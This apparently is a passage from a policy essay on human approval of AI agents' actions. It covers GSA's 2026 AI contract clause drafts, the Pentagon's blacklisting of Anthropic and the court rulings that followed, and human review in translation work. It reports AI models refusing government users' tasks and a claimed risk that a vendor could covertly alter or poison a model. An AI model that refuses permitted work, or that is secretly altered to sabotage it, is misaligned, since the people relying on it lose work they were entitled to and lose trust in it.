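Some buyers may be pushing vendors toward less human oversight. Gartner's *Ditch the Full Autonomy Fantasy Before It Kills Your AI Agent Renewals* (2026) warns technology companies that customers are comparing the human oversight AI agents need with the staff cuts they expected. Gartner advises vendors to change how they measure the return on an agent and how they deal with customers after the sale. A vendor worried about renewals could also make its agent ask for approval less often.

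## US civilian agencies: oversight rules and the GSA contract clause

Memos from the White House budget office set requirements for how US civilian agencies buy and use AI, and contract terms set out what vendors must supply. An approval step depends on both, because the vendor has to build an agent that can wait for approval and the agency has to provide someone to give or refuse it.

The Office of Management and Budget issued two memos in 2025, M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it. M-25-21 requires human oversight for "high-impact" uses, broadly those that can significantly affect people's rights or safety, though agencies can waive the requirement.

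An instruction like this matters most where a mistake mainly hurts people outside the agency, as when an AI agent wrongly stops someone's benefits. The memo gives the agency a reason to pay for a careful check even if the check wouldn't save it money, at least until someone grants a waiver.

The memos don't bind vendors, so agencies also need contract terms. Many of those terms come from the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency. GSA runs the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts that agencies use to order commercial products and services. A clause in the Schedule contracts can apply to orders from agencies that have no AI specialist and would never have drafted such a clause themselves.

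### The oversight paragraph in the March draft

GSA released the first draft of its AI clause, 552.239-7001, on 6 March 2026. The draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), required vendors to provide "a means for the Government to implement human oversight, intervention, and traceability". If a system reasoned, retrieved documents or acted as an agent, it also had to summarise the steps between input and output. The summary had to list the main actions and decision points, explain why the system sent a request to one AI model and not another, and link to the sources it used. Agency staff would find this information in the output, an audit trail or, where applicable, the product's screens.

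If an agent handles invoices, such a summary might show that the agent matched an invoice to a known supplier, found new bank details in an email and prepared a payment to the new account. That would help a reviewer who otherwise sees only a name and an amount.

But the paragraph didn't require the agent to wait for approval. It didn't specify which actions should pause, who could approve them or what should happen if nobody answered. A vendor could probably have complied with a stop button and a log, and the summary could have arrived after the payment had gone out. The duty also fell only on the vendor, so an agency that ran the agent with no reviewer would not have breached the paragraph.

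An agency could presumably still have put its own approval requirement into an order, and the paragraph would have helped it get a product that could support that requirement. Two other parts of the draft would also have helped. Vendors would have had to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a new major version of a model before withdrawing the old one, which is long enough to check that the agent still stops when it should. Agencies could also have run automated tests on the live system at any time, including tests that sent it false invoices.

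### A ban on refusals in the same draft

The March draft also limited the safeguards a vendor could impose. Under its terms, the government would have a licence to use the system for "any lawful Government purpose", and the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the vendor's discretionary policies. The law firm Burr & Forman notes in *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* that the government had recently ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company's dispute with the Defense Department over similar "lawful purposes" terms.

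The ban could have affected approval steps because some vendors build them in under their own policies, as OpenAI did with Operator. A vendor could argue that a pause isn't a refusal, since an agency employee can approve the action and let the agent continue. That argument would be weaker if the vendor declined an agency's request to remove the pause. The draft's definition of data outputs included any "action produced by the AI System", so the agency could have argued that the vendor's policy was blocking an output.

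GSA added that the ban would not require vendors to retrain a model. The ban might therefore have applied to confirmation requests produced by a software setting but not to those that resulted from the model's training.

Together, the two provisions let the agency decide how much human oversight to have. It could demand the tools for oversight and also object if the vendor insisted on their use. With coding agents, most early checks came from vendors' defaults. Under the March draft, a federal agency in a hurry could have cited the contract to object to such defaults.

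The oversight paragraph was harder to negotiate away than the ban, because the draft let the agency and the vendor agree to revise the section containing the ban when placing an order, but did not let them do this for the section on oversight.

### What changed in June

Vendors criticised the draft heavily. GSA extended the comment period to 3 April and put off adding the clause to the Schedule contracts. On 17 June it published a new version, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Comments are due by 3 August.

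Jenner & Block lawyers Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) compared the two drafts in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* and reported that the human oversight requirements remained. Vendors still had to give the government a way to oversee and trace what the AI did, and the system still had to summarise its reasoning in a record the government could audit, including for agents.

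The revised clause dropped the ban on refusals and the licence for any lawful purpose. The new licence covered only the purposes defined in the contract and the features the vendor already sold commercially. The firm had warned in March that the two dropped provisions would cause trouble for contractors using commercial AI with built-in safety limits. In this case, industry pressure probably protected human approval, because a vendor could again refuse to sell a version of its agent without approval steps.

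GSA also removed the option for an agency and a vendor to revise parts of the clause by mutual agreement when placing an order. Any adjustment now needed written authorisation from the contracting officer, the official with authority to sign and change the contract. This partly addresses Sanchez-Graells's worry that the department using a system and its vendor will loosen the terms between themselves after the purchase. The requirement works only if the contracting officer hears about the change and is willing to refuse it.

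### What vendors objected to

The June draft drew more than 75 comments. Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies with major objections (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). They disliked the possible exclusion of open-source AI and the "unbiased AI principles" requiring systems to be truthful and politically neutral. Two trade groups, PSC (2026) and the Association for Competitive Technology (2026), also commented. PSC welcomed the narrower licence but called some flow-down duties (duties to impose the same terms on suppliers) unworkable for developers that release their models' weights.

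The most detailed objections to the oversight requirements came from an association of firms that sell to the government. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) pointed out that most contractors don't develop the models they use, and argued that these contractors couldn't compel the disclosure of intermediate steps that the clause required. For example, a firm that sells an agency an invoice agent built on a large AI company's model can record what its own software did, but it can't make the AI company disclose how the model reached a decision.

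The draft offered contractors two ways to show that they had been careful about their suppliers. They could pass the clause's requirements down to the AI company or get a signed statement from the AI company that it had met them. The Coalition considered neither realistic, because large AI companies don't negotiate their standard terms or write separate statements for each customer's contract.

This is a serious problem for regulation by contract. The government may be a very large customer overall, but the firm that has to pass its terms along may be a small customer of the AI company. The Coalition wanted contractors to be able to rely on documents that AI companies already publish, such as security certificates. That would cost little, but an agency would learn little from those certificates about whether an AI agent stops for approval. They mainly cover how a company protects its systems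 and data.

The Coalition suggested a better alternative, in which GSA would negotiate terms directly with the leading AI companies and publish a list of those that accepted. The government would then use its own bargaining power, and it would need to win the argument over oversight tools only once with each company.

The Coalition also commented on a rule that might have hindered human review. To protect government data, the June draft required vendors to restrict human access to it, and listed "response generation without human content review" among the suitable controls. The Coalition noted that a consulting firm's staff have to read an AI system's output to do their jobs. It asked GSA whether vendors' staff could still review output for safety or accuracy, including when an agency had told them to. Read strictly, the draft could have restricted a vendor's checks on an AI agent's work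 even when an agency was paying for them, unless the contracting officer authorised them. The rule was presumably aimed at technicians who run the AI system, but the draft did not distinguish them from reviewers.

The Coalition also objected to keeping an audit log of every use of an AI tool by a contractor's staff, which it called "operationally unworkable". That objection would matter less for an agent that logs its own actions. None of these objections was to human approval of an agent's actions, which the draft didn't require.

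### The final version

GSA issued the clause at the end of September. Robles (2026) reported in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* that industry groups had asked for some of the changes. The clause took effect on 19 October, and GSA planned to add it to the Schedule contracts on 6 November. Contracting officers could also use it immediately and add it to existing contracts.

The final clause applies more clearly to agents than the June version did. The June version exempted AI embedded in "a common commercial product", such as a word processor, and the Coalition wanted to extend the exemption to all business software. That wider exemption might have covered an invoice agent inside an accounting package. According to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the final version lists agentic systems and AI-enabled productivity tools as covered products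 if AI is a material feature and the product handles government data.

It is much less clear whether the oversight paragraph survived. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026), the main news report on the final text, describes the changes since June and doesn't mention the paragraph. This is weak evidence either way, since a reporter describing changes might well leave out an unchanged paragraph. GSA did not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison of the versions.

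| | March draft | June draft | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools for human oversight and tracing | Required | Required | Not mentioned in Will's report |
| Prime contractor's duty regarding AI suppliers | Responsible for their compliance | Due diligence in choosing and overseeing them | "Best efforts" to vet them |
| Government's right to suspend use | Until the vendor fixes performance problems | Same | At any time |
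| Vendor's liability for the cost of removing a system after termination for cause | No cap | Contracting officer sets a cap | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

If the paragraph survived in its earlier form, agencies get oversight tools that nobody has to use. If GSA removed it, an agency that wants those tools must request them in its own order. GSA probably did not replace it with a requirement to get approval for particular actions, because neither draft had one and most of the known changes made the clause easier for vendors to comply with.

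Some provisions that could help protect an approval step survived. Vendors must tell the government within seven days about any material change that weakens the system's "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints". An agency could reasonably argue that this covers an update that stops an agent from asking for approval before it adds a new supplier. The vendor must also provide guidance and technical capability where compliance depends on how the agency sets up the system. That could include help with approval settings, but only if something else in the clause or the order requires approvals.

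Some earlier commenters were relieved by the result but still worried about how the clause would work in practice, according to Will (2026) in *‘Hallelujah’*.

### Enforcement against vendors and agencies

The government's strongest power under the final clause is to suspend use of an AI system at any time, without proving that the vendor did anything wrong. But suspension also hurts the agency, which may no longer have enough staff to do the work by hand, so it is unlikely to suspend a system over a missing approval screen.

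Under the drafts, a vendor could have to pay for removing its system if the agency terminated the contract because the vendor had broken the unbiased AI principles, but the drafts did not impose this cost for failing to provide oversight tools. The June version also added a requirement for written notice and a chance to fix the problem before termination for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final version drops most of the language on unbiased AI, and under the 25 percent cap a vendor with a $1 million order would pay at most $250,000 towards removal.

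Much of the evidence of compliance comes from vendors and their suppliers. As Wiley explains, a contractor shows compliance by passing terms down to subcontractors, collecting their statements and documenting its own checks. It must report its own material violations within 72 hours. The June draft had required a report of "any known non-adherence", which the Coalition considered far too broad. The new wording will reduce paperwork, but it lets the vendor judge whether a failure is serious enough to report.

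The final clause keeps the government's right to run automated tests, which is a more independent check. Agencies can test for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and anything else they choose. An agency could include approval steps in these tests if its staff know how to design them. A similar right would have helped the city employees in Johnson and colleagues' study when vendors withheld accuracy figures.

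People outside government would find it hard to check whether approval steps work. The March draft let agencies request documents on how a system makes decisions, but barred them from disclosing a vendor's confidential material unless the law required it. A benefits claimant or a journalist would probably not learn that an approval step had failed until the harm became public.

None of these sanctions helps if an agency's own managers switch off the approval step. If the use is high-impact, the agency may then have broken M-25-21, but that is a matter between the agency and the budget office. The draft clauses linked vendors' duties to the memo in only one modest way, by requiring vendors to supply information for the impact assessments that agencies must complete under it.

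### How easily GSA could withdraw the clause

GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", an approved departure from its own purchasing regulation that covers a whole category of contracts. A senior official can approve one by memo. In July, Koses (2026), GSA's senior procurement executive, approved a set of other deviations in *GSA Acquisition Regulation (GSAR) Class Deviations in Response to Executive Order 14275*, an earlier version of the memo that now contains the AI clause.

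A deviation stays in force until GSA rescinds it or turns it into a formal rule. A formal rule takes longer because GSA must publish a proposal in the Federal Register and accept public comments. GSA had already sought comments on the AI clause twice, but less formally. GSA (2026) told vendors that it would consider their comments on the first draft without responding formally.

GSA plans a formal rulemaking but has not announced dates. The clause may face some resistance within the government, because the July memo belongs to a programme for cutting purchasing regulations. The programme requires agencies to minimise rules unless they are based on a statute or executive order, are essential to sound purchasing, or follow the government's model text. GSA could argue that protecting government data is essential, but that argument would be harder to make for a paragraph that gives agencies oversight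 tools they may never use.

If GSA rescinded the clause, existing contracts would presumably keep it until amended, but new contracts could leave it out. A vendor deciding whether to build better approval tools for federal customers therefore can't be sure the clause will still be in use when the tools are ready.

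## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a buyer that rejected a seller's limits

In early 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, cut off Anthropic, which would not allow its models to be used in weapons that kill without a human decision. The department wanted to decide for itself whether to keep people involved.

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon were looser than its ordinary ones, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

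The weapons ban resembled an approval step, but it didn't specify who had to approve a strike or how much time that person should get to decide. Anthropic also couldn't see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its written limits. While those limits were in place, the department gave Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting.

### From negotiation to blacklisting

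In autumn 2025 the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its internal AI platform, and asked for the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on weapons and surveillance.

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy memo that extended this demand to every contract for AI services. Within 180 days, each contract had to include "any lawful use" language, which would stop a vendor from forbidding anything the law allows. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, notes that Hegseth also told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". She interprets this as covering safeguards inside the model as well as contract terms.

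Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the department had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Although that would treat Claude as a danger to national security, he said he might instead treat it as essential and use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without the limits.

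Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation. Hegseth also declared that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March. A day later Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated for the department, emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "we are very close here", but they did not reach a deal.

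### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's announcement. OpenAI has published only parts of the text. Tillipman explains that these parts allow any lawful use and refer to existing law and policy on autonomous weapons, surveillance and intelligence. OpenAI says the agreement ties these references to the rules "as they exist today", but outsiders can't check how it does so without the full contract.

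OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced amendments on 2 March, after hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter supporting Anthropic and some users boycotted OpenAI. One amendment stated that the department would not "intentionally" use the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. Tillipman warns that "intentionally" could leave room for surveillance that happens as a by-product of another task. The department also affirmed that its intelligence agencies would need a new agreement to use OpenAI's services.

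On weapons, the two companies' terms differ mainly in who interprets them. Anthropic wanted an explicit ban, while OpenAI accepted the department's own policy as the limit, which leaves the department to decide what that policy means.

OpenAI may nonetheless have kept more practical control than Anthropic had. OpenAI says it runs its models for the department only in the cloud, operates safety software that can block requests, and involves staff with security clearances. Anthropic handed over a finished model. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the department excluded Anthropic but accepted a supplier better able to interrupt an operation.

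### What the department's weapons policy requires

The department's policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09 (revised in January 2023), requires that weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate" as a person approving each strike. A commander could choose an area, a time period and a type of target, then activate a weapon that finds and attacks targets on its own.

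Senior officials must review most such weapons before development and again before the military fields them, although the deputy secretary can waive the review in urgent cases. Some defensive systems are exempt, including supervised ones that protect ships and bases from incoming missiles. A person might be too slow to approve every interception.

An approval step in software would apply to each strike, whereas the directive mostly governs how the department designs, tests and authorises a whole type of weapon. The department can also change the directive without asking a supplier or Congress. A contractual ban like Anthropic's adds an outside party that can object to a breach if it learns of one.

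None of the three ensures that the person making the decision pays attention. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude, working inside the contractor Palantir's Maven system, was proposing targets in the war with Iran. Anthropic's ban would allow this as long as a person made the final decision, and it set no minimum time for that decision. An officer with a long list of targets could become as inattentive as the software testers who approved dangerous commands.

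### The case for the department

The department holds that the law and its own policies already govern its use of AI, and that a supplier shouldn't add further rules. Voters can remove a president and Congress can restrict the military, but neither chose Anthropic's management. If every supplier could attach its own conditions, commanders would have to know which company's model was behind each tool before using it.

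The Pentagon's best evidence is Michael's testimony about a meeting on 4 December 2025. He testified that Anthropic's leaders told the department it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of Anthropic's limits. That would be an approval step with the vendor as the approver, and an officer under attack could hardly wait for the vendor to respond.

The judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, disagreed. She found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits, and noted that the call was part of an offer to make exceptions. Under such an offer, though, Anthropic would still decide when to grant an exception.

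Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". He also filed a brief supporting the government.

These arguments give the department good reason to refuse Anthropic's terms, but they are a much weaker justification for barring the company from unrelated work, especially since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

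### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's argument about weapons concerned reliability. Amodei told the department that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of "how these particular models behave", and that it was not second-guessing military expertise. Language models can make mistakes, and the risk grows when they act with little supervision. In weapons, a mistake could kill people before anyone could correct it. Anthropic based its view on its own training and testing of Claude, and it probably knew more about the model's failures than a buyer would.

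This argument would weaken if models became reliable enough, or if the department's own tests showed that they already were. Anthropic's objection to mass surveillance is different, because a more reliable model could make surveillance more effective. Amodei argued that AI allows surveillance "in ways that existing law was not written to address". If he is right, a promise to use Claude lawfully offers little protection against such surveillance.

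Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". That is a good reason for a company to turn down a customer, but a weaker one for an elected government to accept the company's terms. The department could fairly reply that public officials should be the ones to weigh values.

### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had used two laws to designate Anthropic, so the company went to two courts. Lin, the federal judge in San Francisco, suspended one designation in March, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend the other designation.

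On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The department had justified the designation by warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. The department then argued that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a future version, but the department itself tests each new model and decides when to deploy it.

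Lin held that the law in her case applies to covert sabotage by an adversary, not to a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment, and had given it no fair chance to respond. Officials had also skipped required steps. They recorded no discussion of milder measures, and the risk assessment came from Michael, who was then negotiating with the company, instead of from the department's intelligence under secretary.

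But the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also said the department was free to choose its AI supplier. Anthropic won protection from punishment, but the department could still refuse to buy from any company that kept such limits.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, found "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. The judges noted that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. They also mentioned a dispute over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in a military operation overseas.

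The majority rejected the free speech claim, finding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department considered essential. It also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision. Katsas took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail (quoted in Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

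A model that refuses a task in the middle of an operation could lead to deaths, but a contract allowing "any lawful use" would not by itself have prevented Claude's refusals, because they come from its training and safeguards. The majority saw a pattern of refusals as grounds for concern. Lin had also examined refusals at the CDC, the US public health agency, and found that it was using Claude's ordinary commercial version, without the changes made for national security users. She also found that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, which she considered solved.

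Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She had already criticised Hegseth's decision at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Her dissent concerned whether Anthropic fits the 2018 law's definition of a supply chain risk. According to the summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, she argued that it does, but "does" is presumably a misprint for "does not", because otherwise she would have agreed with the majority on that point. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also disputes the majority's reading of the law. He objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words suggest that the law addresses other kinds of threat.

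Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to rehear the case. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

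For now the second designation stands, and it affects companies that had no part in the dispute. Lawyers at Blank Rome suggest in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Ben Dor and Coglianese hoped that government purchasing would spread safeguards to private customers, but it can also discourage contractors from using a supplier because that supplier insisted on a safeguard.

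### Tillipman's critique of rules made by contract

Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks both agreements are a poor way to govern military AI. Contract terms bind only the parties that signed them, so Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons doesn't apply to OpenAI or any later supplier. The government is also usually the first to interpret the terms, and often the only party interpreting them when the AI is used.

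Under ordinary federal contracts, a supplier that disagrees with the government must generally keep working and seek money afterwards. Many military AI deals reportedly use a more flexible form called an "other transaction" agreement, in which the parties have only the remedies they negotiated. When a model reaches the military through another company's product, as Claude did through Palantir's, the developer may not have a direct contract covering that use.

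A supplier can try to end the agreement, but by then the department has already done what the supplier objected to. Even that option may not exist in wartime. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that the administration would have used its legal powers to keep Claude until it found a replacement.

The department could point out that the Constitution, surveillance law and its own directive restrain it whatever a supplier's contract says. Tillipman accepts this, but she thinks officials increasingly use private negotiations to settle how those rules apply to AI. Her point is strongest on surveillance, where the law may permit things that few legislators imagined when they wrote it.

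OpenAI answers that software can prevent a violation as it happens. Tillipman agrees that this may be the best protection available, but Hegseth told the department in his memo to avoid models with such restrictions. Altman told employees he hoped good models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". The September ruling may make this protection harder to keep, because the judges counted built-in restrictions among the reasons for treating Claude as a risk.

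Like contracts, statutes are usually enforced only after a violation. But a statute could bind every supplier and every future defense secretary, and it could make officials personally liable. Until Congress passes one, a contractual limit might be better than none. Vandenbergh defended private environmental rules on the same grounds. The Pentagon dispute supports Tillipman's view that such limits can do little against a determined buyer, though Anthropic's limits stayed in its terms for about two years while the department's leaders had no strong objection.

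### Why Anthropic's refusal had so little effect

Anthropic's refusal could have changed the department's policy only if the department had struggled to replace Claude. It was hard to replace in the short run, which explains the six-month phase-out. But Hegseth could point to other suppliers during the negotiations, and OpenAI signed almost immediately. Altman expected competition to weaken OpenAI's position too. He told employees that at least one rival, which he assumed would be xAI, would effectively tell the government, "We'll do whatever you want."

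Refusing could also have been very expensive for Anthropic, which estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The actual cost is harder to judge, because Lin suspended most of the measures within a month. Anthropic also benefited from some of the publicity, as the boycott of OpenAI helped make Claude the most downloaded app in Apple's App Store. A smaller company with the same principles might not have been able to take the risk.

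Suppliers had more success against GSA's ban on refusals, which the agency dropped after many of them objected. The Pentagon, by contrast, faced a single company whose rivals were willing to sell on the Pentagon's terms. OpenAI got stronger wording on surveillance after its employees and customers complained, so public pressure had some effect even on a supplier that had already signed.

The department could use the same purchasing power to require human approval. A future secretary could order that every contract for AI in weapons include software that waits for an officer's permission before each strike. Suppliers competing for the work would probably build it, but the next secretary could remove the requirement with another memo.

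## Translation and legal work: clients who choose how much human review to pay for

Translators and lawyers sell written work that clients often can't judge, and both can now start from a cheap machine draft. In translation, how much a person checks depends mostly on standards and contracts, so a client can choose to pay for less review. Lawyers also answer to courts for what they file, however much review the client has agreed to pay for.

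### Two standards for human checking

A client that wants a second person to check a translation can ask for ISO 17100, a voluntary standard for translation services from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2015). It covers "revision", in which someone compares the translation with the original and judges whether it suits its purpose. According to Balbo's *Planned Revision of ISO 17100*, someone other than the translator must do this. The reviser needs a translator's qualifications (a translation degree, another degree plus two years' experience, or five years' experience) and knowledge of the subject.

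The company that sells the translation must keep evidence of these qualifications, and it stays responsible for work it subcontracts. An auditor can inspect these records, which is useful because many clients can't read the translations they buy.

ISO 17100 excludes "post-editing", in which a person corrects raw machine translation. Post-editing has its own standard, ISO 18587, which ISO (2017) justified partly by clients' growing demand for machine translation. It can be full, aiming for a text comparable to a human translation, or light, aiming only for one that people can understand. The production stages in ISO 18587 run from the post-editor to a project manager's final verification, with no separate stage for a second linguist. A client who switched from ISO 17100 to ISO 18587 could therefore lose the second linguist and still claim human review.

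The distinction between human translation and post-editing has also become less clear. Under a note in ISO 17100, a translator who uses a machine's suggestion inside translation software isn't post-editing. A translator could presumably accept one suggestion after another and still deliver what counts as a human translation.

ISO plans to update ISO 17100, and Balbo reports a debate over whether post-editing should count as the revision step or as a first translation that still needs revision. If it counts as revision, one person could meet a requirement meant to involve two people. Some in the trade want to merge the two standards.

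The new version of ISO 18587 is further along. DIN (2026), the German standards body, published the draft in September and took comments until 11 November. The 2017 standard covers "full, human post-editing", but the draft's scope drops the word "full", according to DIN's *Translation services*. Crossley's *ISO 18587* reports that the draft will still distinguish light from full post-editing, but that the customer's specifications will guide which one applies. If the final text keeps this wording, a company might be able to claim compliance for whatever level of checking its client ordered.

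### How much work machines now do

The best regular data come from ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025*, which covers work done in 2024. Translation companies used machine translation in 50 percent of their projects, up ten percentage points in a year, and freelancers used it in 54 percent. Post-editing brought in 27 percent of the companies' revenue, up seven points. Human translation without post-editing rose five points to 37 percent, so post-editing seems to have displaced other services more than it displaced human translation.

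These figures are self-reported by 179 companies and 654 freelancers, mostly European, and nearly nine in ten of the companies had revenue below €5 million. Large firms may use machine translation more. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) cites a UK survey by Sakamoto and colleagues in which post-editing made up an average of 23.5 percent of translators' work. Almost two-thirds of those translators did less than a quarter of their work this way, and close to a fifth did more than half.

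Newer evidence supports this. ATC (2026), the trade association for UK language companies, found that almost all these companies now use AI, though to very different extents. TransPerfect (2026), a large translation company that sells AI tools, surveyed 96 business leaders, and 65 percent said they already used AI or machine-assisted translation. In late 2025, 175 members of Quebec's professional association completed a survey by Bowker and Rodrigues. Many reported that clients now insist on AI tools, and more agreed than disagreed that their work had shifted towards post-editing.

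Clients don't always know when a translator uses machine translation. ELIS Research found that 69 percent of freelancers used it on their own initiative, up from 58 percent a year earlier, and 29 percent did so in at least half of their projects. Some of their clients were probably paying for human translation.

None of these surveys measures how much text reaches readers with no human check. Surveys of translators can't count it, because a client doesn't need to hire a translator to publish raw machine output. Companies told ELIS Research that clients were outsourcing less because of AI, which suggests the unchecked share is growing. But the clients' own staff may be checking some of the work they no longer outsource.

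Machine translation is also now good enough that clients may be tempted to skip human review. In a 2026 paper in the European Association for Machine Translation's *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference*, 70 to 98 percent of the segments (roughly, sentences) that a system called AIDA Agents translated for an industrial benchmark were ready to publish without post-editing. That still leaves 20 to 300 faulty segments in a document of 1,000, and a client who can't read the language won't know which they are. Such errors may not matter much in a product description, but one wrong dose in a medicine leaflet could harm a patient.

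### What the check costs

Girletti and Lefer (2025), in *Lost in compensation*, collected rates from freelancers in Belgium and Switzerland between June 2024 and January 2025. Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.10 a word for translation, €0.06 for post-editing and €0.03 for revision. At those rates, an agency would pay freelancers the following for a 10,000-word manual:

| Work ordered | Cost to the agency |
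|---|---|
| Translation, then revision by a second person | €1,300 |
| Translation only | €1,000 |
| Post-editing, then revision by a second person | €900 |
| Post-editing only | €600 |

Choosing the last option instead of the first cuts the freelance bill by more than half. Actual bills are often lower, because agencies usually discount text that their translation software finds similar to earlier work.

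Machine translation also changes what a client can cut to save money. When a person translates the text, revision makes up less than a quarter of the freelance bill. When the client buys only post-editing, the whole bill pays for someone to check and correct the machine's output, so a further discount means less checking or lower pay for the checker. The buyer of an invoice agent faces much the same choice.

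Paying by the word also discourages careful reading. Belgian agencies that paid revisers by the hour paid about €38. A reviser on €0.03 a word has to revise well over 1,000 words an hour to earn as much, and slowing down over a difficult paragraph lowers the reviser's hourly earnings. Most freelancers in both countries preferred hourly pay for revision and post-editing because it accounts for how bad the original text is.

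Some clients pay post-editors by the hour. Swiss freelancers who worked for clients directly, without an agency, charged this way in 44 of the 62 cases they described, at an average of about CHF 94. Hourly pay doesn't prove that anyone read carefully, but it removes the financial penalty for doing so. Under another method, post-editors earn according to how much of the text they change, so someone who read a correct translation closely and rightly left it alone would earn almost nothing.

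Freelancers seem to have borne much of the pressure on prices. Translation companies told ELIS Research that their profits had fallen, yet their reported gross margin on translation stayed at 38 percent. Only 57 percent of freelancers said they earned enough from their work, and 23 percent were considering quitting. If experienced freelancers leave, clients who still want a qualified reviser may struggle to find one.

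### Where human translation lasted

National public agencies have been the slowest to adopt post-editing. It made up only 2 percent of the translation work they outsourced, compared with an average of 16 percent for all the in-house language departments that ELIS Research surveyed. The agencies may value accuracy more, but they may also have secrecy rules or slow purchasing procedures. The figure doesn't show whether a second person revised the human translations.

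Institutional demand may not last. Bowker and Rodrigues report that Canada's Translation Bureau, which serves the federal government, plans to cut a quarter of its workforce by 2030. Canada's language laws require translations into English and French, but this protects demand for translated text much better than the jobs of the people who check it.

Buyers' support for ISO 17100, the best-known standard for human revision, may be weakening. The share of language departments that require it from suppliers fell from 23 to 18 percent in a year. Only 71 departments took part in the 2025 survey and the mix of organisations had changed, so a handful of respondents could account for the drop. But even before the drop, fewer than one in four departments required the standard, although they know more about translation than most buyers.

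Legal translation is a partial exception. Slightly more departments than before required ISO 20771, a standard for individual legal translators, and some respondents expected more demand for sworn translations. In many countries, courts and registries accept certain documents only if an authorised translator has certified them. This keeps a named person responsible for the text, though the law there doesn't usually require a second person to revise it.

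For medical texts, a US rule came close to requiring an approval step. In 2024 the federal health department told hospitals and other providers that receive its funds to have a qualified human translator review machine translations when accuracy is essential or the text is critical to a patient's rights or care. Hospitals could no longer treat this review as optional. The rule protects patients, who bear the harm from a bad translation but have no say in what the hospital buys.

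### What clients ask of law firms

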